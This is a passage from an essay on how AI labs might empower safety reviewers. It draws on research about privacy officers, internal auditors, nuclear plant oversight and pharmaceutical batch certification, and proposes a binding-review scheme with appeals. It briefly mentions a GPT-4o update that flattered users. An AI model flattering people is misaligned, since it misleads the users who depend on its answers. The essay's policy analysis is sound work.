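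These results can fit together if the title matters less than the power that comes with it. Applying the bank studies to OpenAI would mean checking whether Saachi Jain is among the best-paid executives and whether she can go to the board without her manager's permission. In July 2026 she was two levels below the chief research officer. The comparison is limited because a bank can estimate its losses from decades of loan data, while a lab has no such record for catastrophes. But the lack of a record makes a warning easier to dismiss at a lab, so the person giving it may need even more rank.

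### What happened to privacy officers

Corporate privacy officers are probably the closest counterparts to responsible AI staff. They joined technology companies to protect people who had no say in the companies' decisions, and they too depended on engineers to change anything. Two bodies of research reach conflicting conclusions about how well this worked.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in the United States and four European countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found the strongest officers in the United States and Germany, where they had access to senior management and colleagues in the business units who built privacy into products. American law added to officers' influence partly because it was vague. The Federal Trade Commission could punish "unfair or deceptive" practices without saying in advance what those were, so companies needed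 someone to predict what it would punish. A vague law can therefore give a reviewer more power than a detailed law that anyone can follow with a checklist.

Ari Waldman reached a much darker conclusion in *Industry Unbound* (2021), after interviewing and observing people inside technology companies. He found that the companies had plenty of policies, training and assessments, but their products went on collecting data much as before. Ahlawat and colleagues quote his view that privacy workers are so constrained that their work "ends up serving corporate surveillance interests". A company could show a regulator extensive paperwork, and the regulator might accept it as proof of compliance.

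Bamberger and Mulligan chose privacy officers known as leaders in the field, who had reason to describe their work as effective, while Waldman paid more attention to engineers and junior staff. A chief privacy officer can have a real say at executive meetings and still have little effect on an engineer who has never heard of the policy. Waldman's evidence should count for more on what reached the product, because he looked more closely at the people who build it.

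Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can't tell its data protection officer how to do the job or dismiss them for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management, but only as an adviser. A similar rule for AI safety staff would make it safer for them to disagree with leadership, but leadership could still ignore them.

Deng and colleagues draw a similar lesson from research on responsible AI and want laws to favour "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". For the tool that ranks job applicants, compliance would depend on whether somebody tested it for bias under a procedural law, and on how often it wrongly rejects older applicants under a substantive one. Only the substantive law gives the ethics worker a reason to insist on a repair.

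### Auditors and reactor operators

Jonas Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that labs should have internal auditors, as many large companies do. These companies divide the control of risk into three "lines". Product teams manage the risks they create, risk and compliance staff advise and monitor them, and internal auditors check whether the first two are doing their jobs. The head of audit reports to the board, which also approves their appointment and pay, so management can't easily get rid of an auditor who criticizes it.

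An auditor might check, for the last ten launches, when the reviewers got each model, what they recommended and which recommendations leadership rejected. The auditor wouldn't decide whether to launch a model, but the board would learn about a pattern such as one-week reviews without waiting for somebody to resign. The EU's code of practice encourages labs to have someone check their risk management, and gives a head of internal audit as an example of who could do it.

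Internal auditors have weaknesses too. They are still employees, they may lack the skill to judge a difficult experiment, and they usually review decisions after they are made. No study has tested whether an internal audit function makes an AI lab safer.

At American nuclear plants, the kind of model David Robinson had in mind for AI, staff who check quality must have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when these conflict with safety. Most AI reviewers would want the same protection. If GPT-4o's testers had worked under that rule, they could have argued that the fixed launch date was a violation.

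The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site about every two years. The institute shares its ratings privately with chief executives, who don't want to look bad in front of their peers. Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that companies cooperated because they all understood that one bad accident could close the whole industry.

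Peer pressure alone wasn't enough, however. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the institute's criticism then helped force out the company's top executives. The institute's inspectors knew more about the plant than the regulator did, but they needed the regulator's power to back them up.

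Even both together can fail. The regulator's staff wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to close for inspection by the end of 2001, but they accepted the owner's request to run it until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. Ordinary pressure to keep a profitable plant running was enough to delay the inspection, without any race pressure.

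AI labs differ from nuclear plants in ways that make all this harder to copy. A reactor's design stays much the same for decades, and engineers broadly agree on what makes it safe. Labs release a new model every few months and still argue about how to test it. Labs also compete directly, unlike most of the power companies that set up the institute, so they will be less willing to let a rival's engineers look around.

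### Should unelected staff be able to stop a launch?

A fair objection to giving safety staff more power is that nobody elected them, shareholders can't vote them out, and they may be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The fear now looks exaggerated, though the gradual release may have been a sensible experiment.

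Reviewers also have lopsided incentives. People will blame them if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but if they delay a model that would have helped doctors diagnose a rare disease, the patients who lose out will probably never know. Reviewers with a veto will therefore tend to use it too often.

Part of this objection also applies to executives, since nobody elected Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. Investors and directors can replace a chief executive, but the people who bear most of the risk from a model are usually neither. So it makes sense to ask what reasons each decision-maker must give and who can correct a mistake.

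Some industries already give an employee a veto. European law requires a drug manufacturer to have a "qualified person" who must certify each batch of medicine before the company can sell it. Few people see this as an attack on management. It works because the standard is written down and a laboratory can usually tell whether a batch meets it. A general veto over anything harmful an AI model might do would be much harder to defend, because staff would be enforcing their own opinions.

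A lab could make review binding without giving reviewers unlimited power. Reviewers could block a release only by naming a published rule and giving written evidence within a fixed time, perhaps ten days. The chief executive could appeal to a board committee but couldn't personally overrule the reviewers. The committee would also have a deadline, and would record its reasons where outside evaluators could read them. If reviewers missed their deadline, an ordinary product would go ahead, but a model that might have catastrophic capabilities would wait.

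Under these rules, the testers who felt in 2025 that the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly "off" couldn't have blocked it, because they had no rule to cite. They might have gotten a few days to work out what was bothering them. With Astra, the reviewers could have cited the Critical threshold, and the chief executive would have needed the committee's consent to continue without stricter controls.

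Appeals would take time, and a committee that meets rarely may not understand the evidence. It could also side with the chief executive in every case, and the new power would then have no practical effect. But the record would show this, or show that the reviewers were overcautious and kept losing their appeals. Leadership could then replace a poor reviewer or rewrite a bad rule, and would have to explain why.
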